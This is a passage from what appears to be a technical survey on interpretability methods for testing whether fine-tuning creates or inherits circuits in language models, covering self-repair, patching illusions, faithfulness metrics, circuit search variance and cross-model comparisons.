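A simplified example shows how normalisation can do this. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), normalisation divides it by its length of 5, and the margin is the first number of the result, 0.60. One head contributed (1, 1) to the vector. Its share of the margin is 1/5, or 0.20, so we might expect a margin of 0.40 without it. But removing the head leaves (2, 3), which has a length of 3.61, so the margin is 0.55 and has fallen by less than a quarter of the expected amount.

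More recent work suggests that layers cancel each other's output even without an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The average was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, so each layer partly reverses the one before. They also report that the next layer scales its correction to the size of the earlier contribution. Ablating a layer should therefore remove some of the correction too, and the margin may move less than the layer's direct contribution suggests.

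Self-repair develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. A fine-tuned model and its starting model will therefore usually share it, but its strength may differ between them. If the starting model has a backup for some head and fine-tuning weakens that backup, ablating the head has little effect before fine-tuning and a large effect afterwards, so an inherited route looks as if fine-tuning created it. A useful check is to compare the head's direct contribution to the margin in both models. If it hasn't changed, the difference in the ablation results probably comes from the backup.

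### Causes that hide each other

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these problems to a puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the network in which either of two heads suffices is an example. Backup heads are instead an example of preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so removing the first cause reveals the second.

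In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstration of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect, though it can be very small. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) removed connections one at a time from circuits in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In the median circuit found by a standard gradient method, no single removal lowered accuracy by even five percentage points. This shows that a connection can belong to a working circuit and still seem irrelevant when it is tested alone. It doesn't prove overdetermination, because accuracy can hide many small changes in the margin.

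Mueller proposes testing for sufficiency as well as necessity. Finding overdetermined causes may also require searching over groups of components, though testing every group is impossible in practice.

When two routes are each sufficient for a classification, ablating either one alone reveals neither. This overdetermination can make an inherited route look created, or hide a created one. If the starting model has two sufficient routes and fine-tuning disables one, single ablations reveal the remaining route only after fine-tuning, so it looks new. If fine-tuning instead adds a second sufficient route beside an old one, single ablations of the fine-tuned model reveal neither, and a researcher who already knows the old route may attribute the whole decision to it and miss the new one.

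Mueller also warns that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first does not necessarily cause the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, head A may affect head B, and B may affect the verdict, even though changing A leaves the verdict the same. Testing the two connections separately is therefore weak evidence for a route that runs through both.

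A search can also miss the start of a route if it keeps only components that clearly affect the output. In Pythia-70M, an earlier study had found a layer 3 feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the logits, and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. If fine-tuning attached a new detector to an old answer-writing head, a search based only on the margin could miss the detector and report the whole route as inherited.

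### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Some experiments patch a single direction in an activation, as Tigges and colleagues did with sentiment. Makelov and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

The arithmetic needs only two numbers. Suppose the first number in an activation is −1 for benign scripts and 1 for malicious ones, but no later component reads it. The second number is 0 for both classes, and later components add four times its value to the margin. In ordinary use, this activation therefore contributes nothing to the verdict. Now patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), which gives the benign run the malicious run's sum of the two numbers and leaves their difference alone:

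| Activation | Value | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Benign run | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Malicious run | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Benign run, patched along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 4 |

The sum is now 1 and the difference is still −1, so the patched activation is (0, 1), which neither class produces. The patch has used the class information in the first number to switch on the second. Copying the whole activation from the malicious run, or only the second number, would have had no effect. Both tests take little compute and can be used to check any result that depends on one direction.

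In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it can also cover explanations that researchers would want to accept. They attributed the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Their objection limits what a failed check proves, but the checks are still useful because, as the example above shows, a direction can control the verdict in an experiment without controlling it in normal use.

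A route that fine-tuning created can look inherited. A direction learned from the fine-tuned model might produce the verdict "malicious" in the starting model by switching on a pathway that no real script activates there. In that case, the fine-tuned model would have inherited the last part of the route, but fine-tuning would have created the connection from the evidence to that part.

### Faithfulness scores that depend on the test

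A faithfulness score measures how well a circuit performs when the researcher ablates everything else, and there are many ways to do that. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths
- the replacement value
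- the token positions affected
- whether the intervention removes evidence or restores it
- whether it acts on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices in testing a circuit. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described a circuit made of connections but tested it by keeping whole attention heads. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit's score depends on these choices as well as on the circuit itself.

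The choice of which connections to keep during testing can alone determine whether a circuit appears to work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of circuits in Pythia models. The stricter test kept only the connections in the circuit. The looser one kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the looser test.

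The ablation itself can produce a circuit's correct answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) retested the "Mary and John" circuit, which supposedly works by finding the repeated name and suppressing it. Before the part about the drink, they inserted a remark that Mary was happy, so that both names were repeated and the circuit should have failed. Instead, it favored the correct name by a larger margin than the full model did, and the gap between the circuit and the model grew when Mary was mentioned a third time.

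| Times the prompt mentions Mary | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. The heads that detect repetition receive input from many positions, but the circuit includes only the connection from the second "John". The test replaces the other connections with averages, so the heads respond only to "John", which is always the wrong answer. The circuit then suppresses that name and gets the prompt right. In a script classifier, an ablation that spared only the position of the suspicious command could produce an equally high score.

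The heads did generalise, which the faithfulness scores alone would not have shown. New searches on the two longer prompts found circuits that contained every head of the original, with 92% and 85% overlap in connections.

When comparing models, researchers should use the same ablation in both and test connections as well as components. If fine-tuning only added a connection between two existing heads, a test of components alone would keep all of those heads' outgoing connections. It cannot show whether the new connection was needed, so the circuit may look wholly inherited. Replacement values can cause the opposite error. If they come from the fine-tuned model and are unusual for the starting model, an inherited circuit may fail in the starting model and look as if fine-tuning created it.

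### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even with a fixed test, several circuits may pass. Méloux and colleagues (2025, summarised by Bayat Makou and colleagues) listed every possible explanation of tiny networks trained on logic functions. They found many circuits that made no errors, and the number grew quickly with network size.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could do the "Mary and John" task with all others set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both circuits.

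Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads that become active only after damage. Their removal test gives some reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. The remaining connections weren't enough to do the task, perhaps because the second circuit needed the ones it shared with the first. The search also optimises directly for right answers, so it may assemble a computation that the intact model never performs.

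Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for natural variation between circuits instead of forcing circuits to differ. Their models continued a repeated sequence, for example by completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and ran the circuit search three times on each. With five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated runs on the same band. The average overlap between repeats, as a share of all the connections in either circuit, was 0.79 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest.

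The differences hardly mattered to performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to every band, added those found for only one band, and measured the improvement on all bands. Depending on the model, the other bands improved on average 81% to 97% as much as the band the added connections came from. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. The failure to find separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens is therefore unlikely to be due to the tests being unable to detect them.

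Changing the method seems to affect the resulting circuit more than rerunning the same method does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies choices such as the search objective, the ablation, the metric and the prompts. The resulting circuits had lower instability scores than random circuits of the same size (0.27 versus 0.42), but their functional agreement was close to chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the tokens and the sample in their main comparison, which may explain why their circuits were interchangeable.

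Several recent proposals aim to stabilise the search. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same larger set. A modified gradient method selected more consistent circuits across the samples than the standard one, with similar faithfulness. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so pooling templates can further confuse the results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on many versions of the data with examples deleted. Across 40 random seeds, even its least stable circuits overlapped by more than 0.95, but these circuits were for image recognition. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a simpler option, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five points.

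When testing whether fine-tuning created or inherited a circuit, the main danger is running the circuit search only once in each model. Even without fine-tuning in between, the circuits found by two runs in Pythia-1.4B typically share only 39% of their connections, so inherited connections could easily look created. Researchers need to repeat the search in both models, and should then test whether the circuits do the same job.

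### Which search methods do best

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) gives higher scores to methods that find small, well-performing circuits. Bayat Makou et al. report that edge attribution with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) had the best average performance and that other gradient methods were close.

Later results largely support EAP-IG. Senthil Kumar compared methods on four tasks in eight models, growing each circuit until its accuracy was within five points of the full model's. Circuits from plain edge attribution were on average 2.3 times as large as those from EAP-IG, and circuits built in random order were about 13 times as large. But when Senthil Kumar checked an implementation of EAP-IG against exact patching on a small graph of GPT-2, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.55.

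EAP-IG did much worse on the sequence-copying task. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared it with ACDC, the automated backward search that tests connections by actually patching them. In the three largest models, EAP-IG recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy at the circuit sizes ACDC had chosen, while ACDC recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG scores every connection separately, so the top-ranked ones may not form a working path. The two studies are compatible because Senthil Kumar allowed EAP-IG as many connections as it needed.

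Which components appear to matter can also depend on the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit.

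A circuit this unspecific will probably appear in the starting model whatever fine-tuning did, so a route that fine-tuning created could look inherited. Researchers can guard against this error by ablating an unrelated task's circuit as a control. They can also get more specific circuits by working with single neurons, but these circuits vary much more from one example to the next. With EAP-IG, the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for attention heads and MLP blocks.

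### Pairing and hold-out tests in a classification study

Liu's study of in-context fixation applies several of these safeguards to a two-class decision. Pythia-1B classifies a description of a dog after eight examples labelled "cat". Liu replaced the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from matched prompts whose examples were properly labelled. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 average for the properly labelled prompts. Liu reports a recovery of 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 112%.

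Liu also tried mean patching, which copies in an average over other prompts instead of the activation from the matched prompt. Recovery rose to 108.1%, but this is not an improvement, because a figure above 100% means the patched model was more confident than the unpatched model was on the prompts that supplied the activations. Liu attributes the excess to a small upward bias in mean patching. If a comparison between models used mean patching for one and matched pairs for the other, this bias could look like an effect of fine-tuning.

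To check that the three layers were special, Liu tested all 560 possible sets of three. The chosen set ranked second, and the average set recovered only 18%. That high rank could partly reflect luck, so Liu also split 20 random orderings of the eight examples into four groups and measured recovery on each. The average was 102.9%. The highest recovery, 116.8%, came from the one group that overlapped with the orderings used to rank the 560 sets. The other three groups averaged 98.2% (95.3%, 95.3% and 104.1%).

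The overlap raised the result by nearly five points, though the circuit passes comfortably without it. Every ordering contains the same eight examples, so the test shows that the circuit doesn't depend on their order, but not that it would work with new examples. A script classifier would need a stricter split that keeps whole families of scripts out of the search.

Held-out data matter even more when comparing two models. If researchers choose the heads that score best in the fine-tuned model and then test both models on the same scripts, luck will tend to inflate only the fine-tuned model's result. Fine-tuning could then seem to have strengthened, or even created, a route that the model inherited. Testing both models on scripts that weren't used to choose the heads removes this bias.

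## Finding the circuit in both models and comparing

The obvious way to test whether fine-tuning created a circuit is to search for it separately in the starting model and the fine-tuned model, then compare the results. Fetterman's conclusion about PowerShell scripts also depends on comparing two models. Both searches should use the same inputs, margin, replacement values and stopping rule, but neither should use the other's results. Running the starting model's circuit unchanged in the fine-tuned model can show that the old heads still work, but it can't reveal new ones.

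Researchers can compare the circuits' components, the connections between them and the strength of those connections. All three matter, as a hypothetical classifier shows. In both the original and fine-tuned models, researchers find head A, which detects a suspicious command, and heads B and C, which write the verdict.

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A, B, C | A, B, C |
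| Connections between heads | A to B | A to B, A to C |
| Fall in the margin after removing A | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The fine-tuned model inherited all the heads in its circuit, but the connections show that fine-tuning created a second route, through C. The strengths show that the verdict depends on A almost four times as much as before, but they don't show why. A might write a stronger signal, B might respond more to the same signal, or the whole increase might come through C.

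How researchers choose the heads for each list also affects the comparison. A list of the top eight heads always has eight members, even if the starting model can't do the task and the ranking is mostly noise. A list of every head whose removal lowers the margin by at least 0.5 can be empty, which is a clearer sign that a route is missing. But if fine-tuning doubled the effect of every head, some old heads would reach the 0.5 threshold for the first time and look new.

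### How much overlap to expect

Suppose that each search picked *k* heads at random from the *N* heads in the model. The probability that the two lists have exactly *m* heads in common is

```
P(m) = C(k, m) × C(N - k, k - m) / C(N, k)
```

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The first factor counts the ways to choose the shared heads from the first list, and the second counts the ways to fill the rest of the second list with other heads. The average overlap is *k*²/*N*.

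If two lists of three are drawn at random from 10 heads, the probability that they share at least two is (3 × 7 + 1)/120, or 18%, so an overlap of two out of three could easily be chance. With 336 heads and lists of eight, the average overlap is only 0.19, and the lists have no heads in common 82% of the time. The probability of sharing at least seven is (8 × 328 + 1) divided by about 3.7 quadrillion, or 7 in 10 trillion.

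Such a small probability rules out random picking, but a search can also return many of the same components for different tasks. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used EAP-IG to compare circuits for different kinds of arithmetic. The circuits for addition and subtraction shared 51 of their 100 highest-scoring connections with those for multiplication and division, and 42 with those for continuing number sequences. Two random sets of 100 from a pool of 10,000 connections would share one on average. An overlap of 50 between a starting model and its fine-tuned version would therefore be far above chance, but no higher than the 51 shared by circuits for two different tasks.

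That makes an unrelated task a better control than chance. The researcher runs the same search on it and checks that the two models' circuits for the same task overlap clearly more than the circuits for different tasks. The control should resemble the main task in format. For a script classifier, the control could be labeling the same scripts by a harmless property, such as whether they contain a loop. Any heads that merely read the question or write a one-word label should then appear in the circuits for both tasks, and the researcher can discount them.

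### Nine training recipes from one checkpoint

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, used both controls in the most thorough comparison of this kind. They studied what a model does when its prompt contradicts something it has memorised. For example, given "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", the model can follow the prompt and answer "Rome", or follow its memory and answer "Paris". Choosing between these two answers is much like classification.

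They first asked the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 4,000 questions without context and kept the 1,089 it answered correctly. They then added false contexts to these questions and, among the answers that clearly followed either context or memory, measured the share that followed the context. They trained the model in nine ways and tested each version on the same 1,089 questions.

Five of the recipes used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Three used supervised fine-tuning and one used DPO. For six of the nine, Gupta and Gupta also removed each of the model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight whose removal had the largest effect. The last column of the table shows how many of these eight heads were also on the starting model's list.

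| Training | Followed the context | Top-8 heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.8% | |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 56.9% | 8 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stressing evidence | 59.5% | 8 |
| GRPO, extra reward for citations | 56.3% | not tested |
| GRPO, extra reward for making use of the context | 57.7% | not tested |
| GRPO, reward for following false contexts | 56.6% | not tested |
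| Supervised, no false contexts | 58.3% | 7 |
| Supervised, mixture of true, false and irrelevant contexts | 60.2% | 7 |
| Supervised, mostly false contexts | 62.0% | 7 |
| DPO, pairs about false contexts | 64.6% | 7 |

When the main recipes were repeated with four random seeds, DPO gained an average of 9.2 points and supervised training on mostly false contexts gained 6.3. The two GRPO recipes included in the repeats gained 0.6 and 1.7 points, neither clearly different from zero. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the share from 58.6% to 96.4%.

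Reinforcement learning may still be able to teach a model to follow its context, despite the weak GRPO results. The recipes differed in data and amount of training as well as method, and four of the five GRPO rewards didn't directly favour following a false context. Those runs did improve at what was rewarded, with the score for correct answers on ordinary questions rising from 0.442 to 0.563. GRPO also had nothing to learn from on 61% of the training questions, because all the sampled answers earned the same reward. Gupta and Gupta tried training the model on 200 supervised examples before GRPO, but this share hardly changed, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

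The heads also overlapped in larger models. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, all four trained models searched had exactly the same top eight heads as their starting model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, which has 784 heads, the DPO-trained model kept seven of the starting model's top eight. The same search on a matched task that only required recalling facts found none of the eight heads in either the 1.5-billion or the 3-billion-parameter model.

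Random lists would share nothing 82% of the time, so a zero is not remarkable in itself. It is useful because it shows that the search doesn't return the same heads for every task. Removing the heads confirmed the difference:

| Heads removed | Fall in the margin, conflict task | Fall in the margin, recall task |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict heads | 6.76 | 0.35 |
| Recall heads | 1.90 | 6.79 |

Removing the conflict heads reversed the model's preference on 84.3% of the conflict prompts and 0.8% of the recall prompts. The recall heads also have some effect on the conflict task, so the separation is incomplete.

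Only one of the eight conflict heads was among the model's ten strongest induction heads, which copy whatever followed the same words earlier in the prompt. The two most important conflict heads ranked 188th and 333rd. These rankings suggest that the conflict heads are not just induction heads, even though the test prompts repeat a phrase and copying would be enough to follow the context.

This overlap is good evidence that training left the most important heads in place, but weaker evidence about where the gains came from. The GRPO recipes kept all eight heads, but supervised training without false contexts kept seven and barely changed the behaviour, so high overlap doesn't distinguish training that improved the behaviour from training that didn't. The search also ranked whole heads, not connections, so it could have missed a change like the new route from A to C in the invented classifier.

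Measuring how far the weights moved takes less compute than searching for heads, but it didn't identify the models whose behaviour changed most. Across ten trained models, the correlation between weight change and the gain in following the context was 0.54, which is not statistically significant with so few models. The weights also moved further in both supervised controls than in either DPO model, although DPO changed behaviour more.

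### A direction measured before training

To test whether the gains depend on something the starting model already had, Gupta and Gupta measured a direction in that model before training. They took the residual stream at the last token after layer 21 of 28, averaged it over prompts where the model followed the context, and subtracted the average over prompts where it followed memory. They repeated the measurement in four of the trained models and found directions whose cosine similarity with the original was between 0.915 and 0.984.

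The direction also barely changed while the behaviour improved. After 160 of 800 steps of DPO, the share of answers that followed the context had risen from 57.7% to 93.2%, which is 92% of the total gain. At every checkpoint, the new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 with the original.

To find out whether the models use the direction, Gupta and Gupta added it to the starting model's residual stream and subtracted it from the trained models'. As a control, they did the same with random directions of equal length. The table gives the share of answers that followed the context.

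| Intervention | Grounding direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the starting model | 56.9% | 46.0% |
| Subtracted from the DPO model | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| Subtracted from the model trained mostly on false contexts | 26.7% | 67.2% |

The researchers fixed the set of questions before intervening because an intervention can make some of the model's answers unclear. Dropping those questions may leave the ones that are easy to answer under the intervention. Correcting this problem in the 3-billion-parameter DPO model increased the measured effect of subtraction from 4 points to 16.

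Subtraction also worked in the other models they tried, but the choice of layer mattered. In a Llama model trained with DPO, subtraction lowered the share by 19.6 points at layer 15 but by only 1.8 at layer 21, where the effect was not statistically significant. Someone who tried only layer 21, the layer that worked in the smallest Qwen model, could easily have concluded that the Llama model didn't use the direction.

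The subtraction results show that the trained models depend on the direction, but they don't show that it carries only what the models gained in training. Without any intervention, the starting model followed the context on 46.7% of questions. Subtraction took both trained models below that level, so it apparently also removed some of the ability they started with. The three models' question sets differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a drop to 26.7%. Part of the drop came from unclear answers, which rose to 41% in the DPO model, compared with 27% under a random direction.

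Adding the direction gives a better measure of how much of the gain it can account for. The DPO model followed the context on 75.9% of these questions, so the share of its gain recovered by steering the starting model is

```
recovery = (56.9 - 46.7) / (75.9 - 46.7) = 35%
```

A larger dose recovered 40% but changed the model's output by more than Gupta and Gupta's limit, and a still larger dose recovered less. Rewording the prompt to ask for the opinion of a person who had stated the false fact worked almost as well as steering, at 55.5%.

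The other 65% of the gain could come from new computation or from changes to existing computation that steering doesn't reproduce. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, whereas training can strengthen existing heads on the prompts where they matter and adjust many layers together. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that a stable direction and a stable list of heads can't rule out new computation elsewhere. The safest conclusion is that fine-tuning reweighted an existing route, and that this explains at least about a third of the gain, though the exact share is unknown.

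The experiments support "pre-existing" in the paper's title only in the sense that the nine recipes didn't have to create the heads and the direction. The starting model had already received instruction training, so both could have come from that stage instead of pretraining.

### Tasks the starting model does badly

A model that already follows its context more than half the time must have some way of doing so. Wang, Hu and colleagues argued that earlier circuit comparisons mostly used tasks like this one, which the starting model already did well, and that fine-tuning might change the circuit more if the model had more to learn. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five arithmetic tasks that it often got wrong. The table shows accuracies for LoRA with rank 16, which sets how many new parameters LoRA trains.

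| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 78.4% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.2% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.3% |

The researchers used EAP-IG on problems kept out of the training data to find a circuit in the starting model and at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. Faithfulness was above 80% for most tasks at every stage, including before fine-tuning.

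Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the model it came from, so high faithfulness before fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the arithmetic circuit already existed. If the model gets four out of five sums wrong, a faithful circuit will reproduce its wrong answers too. Wang, Hu and colleagues altered the problems and repeated the search, and the starting model's circuits changed less than those of a network with random weights. The starting model evidently processed arithmetic consistently, but perhaps not in a way that leads to the right answer.

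They measured change by counting the heads and MLP blocks that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, and doing the same for connections:

```
change rate = (1/n) × [sum over the n steps of the number of changes / size of the initial circuit]
```

If a circuit began with 100 connections and 40, 20 and 10 of them changed over three steps, the change rate would be 23%. In the three tasks the researchers featured, connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Connections changed most in the middle layers, new components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little. They also found that connections changed at a higher rate than components with other forms of fine-tuning, including training all the weights, and in models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

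The counting method explains part of the difference between components and connections. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so fine-tuning could replace nine of a head's ten connections without changing the list of heads. A connection that left the circuit and later returned would also count as two changes, even though it was there at both the start and the end. We therefore can't tell from the change rate how many of the final connections were new.

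Some of the changes must come from the search rather than from fine-tuning, because repeated searches in the same Pythia-1.4B model can return quite different connections. But the number of changes fell steadily from one checkpoint to the next. Unstable searches would add changes at every step, so the extra changes at the beginning probably came from fine-tuning.

A practical test supports this interpretation. Wang, Hu and colleagues picked the five layers whose connections had changed most in a first round of fine-tuning, then trained the original model again with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. Accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the higher rank and the total number of trained parameters was the same. Training was therefore especially useful in the layers whose connections had changed most.

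On these tasks, fine-tuning seems to have built new connections among mostly inherited components. This is consistent with the audit by Gupta and Gupta, which also found stable heads but never compared connections. The two studies' starting models also differed in how well they could already do the task, so we can't tell whether comparing connections in the audit would have shown less change.

### Locating the circuit before the model has learned the task

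If a task is new to the starting model, the components that matter before fine-tuning may not reliably indicate which will matter afterwards. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Static Interpretability* by training only 20% of the weights in Mistral-7B, chosen at random, by their importance in the starting model, or by their predicted importance after fine-tuning.

They made the prediction by training the model very lightly on 1% of the data, measuring how each weight's importance score began to change, and extrapolating that trend over a longer stretch of training. On arithmetic, accuracy was 43.8% with random weights, 55.8% with weights chosen from the starting model, and 98.8% with the predicted weights.

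On a set of language-understanding tasks that includes classifying film reviews as positive or negative, all three choices scored within 1.3 points of each other. (The absolute scores are uncertain because the paper gives figures ten points apart for the same method.) The starting model's circuit may therefore be misleading for arithmetic, but there is little sign that choosing the right weights mattered much for the easier classifications.

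These results are indirect evidence about circuits, because the weights most useful to train are not necessarily those that carry the finished behaviour. A frozen head could still be essential to the answer. But Chen, Zhu and Wang report a closer match to the fully trained model's circuit when they used predicted importance, which supports their claim that the circuit moves. This is another reason to search the fine-tuned model afresh when testing where its circuit came from.

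### The same heads with different work

Even a perfect match between two lists of heads doesn't show what the heads do. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, showed this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, first with correct examples and then with deliberately wrong ones. They could compare the results with the original circuit of name movers and supporting heads, which was known in detail.

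With correct examples, the margin rose from about 3.6 to 11.56 after three passes through the training data, and to 26.83 after a hundred. Chhabra and colleagues searched for the circuit again at seven points and found three sources of the increase:

- Existing heads became stronger. The name mover L9H9, for instance, paid less attention to the repeated name.
- Some heads from outside the original circuit began to do the same work as those inside it.
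- Some backup heads took on the main job. The direct contribution of L10H10, which had been a backup name mover, rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

After a hundred passes, the heads of the original circuit reached a margin only 0.41 below that of the enlarged circuit. Most of the increase in margin came from these old heads, and the new ones duplicated an existing mechanism, so a list of the added heads would have exaggerated how much fine-tuning created here. But GPT-2 already gave the right name about 98% of the time, so there was little need for a new mechanism.

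Fine-tuning on wrong examples reversed the effects of two heads. In one dataset, every sentence repeated the first person's name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through this data, the correct name's margin over the wrong one had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name. L9H9 now promoted the repeated name and suppressed the other one. L11H10, which had previously suppressed the correct name, now suppressed the wrong one. Both heads remained important, so a comparison of head lists would have counted them as inherited.

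The same could happen to a script classifier if someone poisoned its training data by labelling malicious scripts as benign. The heads that write the verdict might stay the same but write the opposite word. Comparing the sign of each head's contribution to the margin would reveal the reversal.

Another dataset ended each sentence with a random name that had not appeared earlier. After three passes through it, the model still narrowly ranked the right name first on a sample prompt, with a logit of 21.70 for "Mary" and 21.40 for "Elizabeth", a name not in the prompt. Accuracy would have shown little of the change inside the model. The name movers had lost their ability to copy the right name, and the heads that normally steer them away from the repeated name were now steering them away from both names.

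Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the damaged models on correct examples. Performance recovered, and the new circuits resembled the original one. L9H9 again copied the right name, more strongly than before. They found similar patterns in a second task, completing a range of years with a later year. This shows that a head can lose a function and regain it. A circuit in a fine-tuned model can therefore match one in an early checkpoint even though training disrupted it in between, and comparing only those two models would miss the disruption.

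### Training that shrinks a circuit

Fine-tuning can also change how many connections a behaviour depends on, which makes overlap harder to interpret. Senthil Kumar developed a training method that changes this number deliberately. Each round ranks the connections, disconnects up to 30% of them, starting with the lowest-ranked, and trains a LoRA adapter so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's outputs. A round counts only if accuracy stays within five points of the full model's and the model still predicts other text almost as well as before.

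Across four behaviours in eight models, this procedure produced smaller circuits than EAP-IG found in the unaltered model in 30 of 32 cases. The average reduction was 8.1-fold. Running the same procedure without changing the weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, so the reduction came from the training and not just from a better search. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also shrank the circuits, to about half their original size.

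The share of the fine-tuned circuit that was already in the original model's circuit is a more relevant measure of inheritance than the overlap as a share of all distinct connections in the two circuits. Suppose the original circuit has 160 connections and fine-tuning keeps 80 of them and adds none. The fine-tuned circuit is then 100% inherited, but the overlap is only 50% of all distinct connections, which could suggest that fine-tuning replaced much of the circuit. By the first measure, Senthil Kumar's condensed circuits were almost entirely inherited. The original model's circuit contained a median of 100% of their connections, compared with 8% for random sets of the same size.

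On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which belonged to the published circuit of 26. A search of the unaltered model needed 61 heads to reach similar accuracy. The behaviour had hardly changed and the missing heads might still be able to contribute, so comparing the two circuits could mislead someone into concluding that training had destroyed most of the mechanism.

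Senthil Kumar cautions that inherited connections don't prove that the computation is unchanged, because the adapter can alter what passes through them. One experiment tested the function directly by intervening on the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. If those heads still had the same function, the intervention should reverse the model's answer. It did so in 93% of pairs in the condensed circuit and 64.5% in the unaltered model, compared with 3% for a random set of the same size. The condensed circuit had apparently kept the old mechanism and come to rely on it more heavily, which is reweighting. Comparing the lists of connections alone could not have shown this.

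## Moving activations between the two models

Two circuits can share most of their heads and connections without being interchangeable. Cross-model patching tests whether an activation from the fine-tuned model still works in the starting model, or the reverse. The researcher gives both models the same input, copies the activation from one into the other, and measures how the output changes.

Ordinary patching, as Zhang and Nanda describe it, uses two runs of the same model on different inputs. Cross-model patching gives both models the same input, so any difference between their margins must come from training. The recovery scale still applies, with the recipient model's own margin at 0 and the donor model's at 1.

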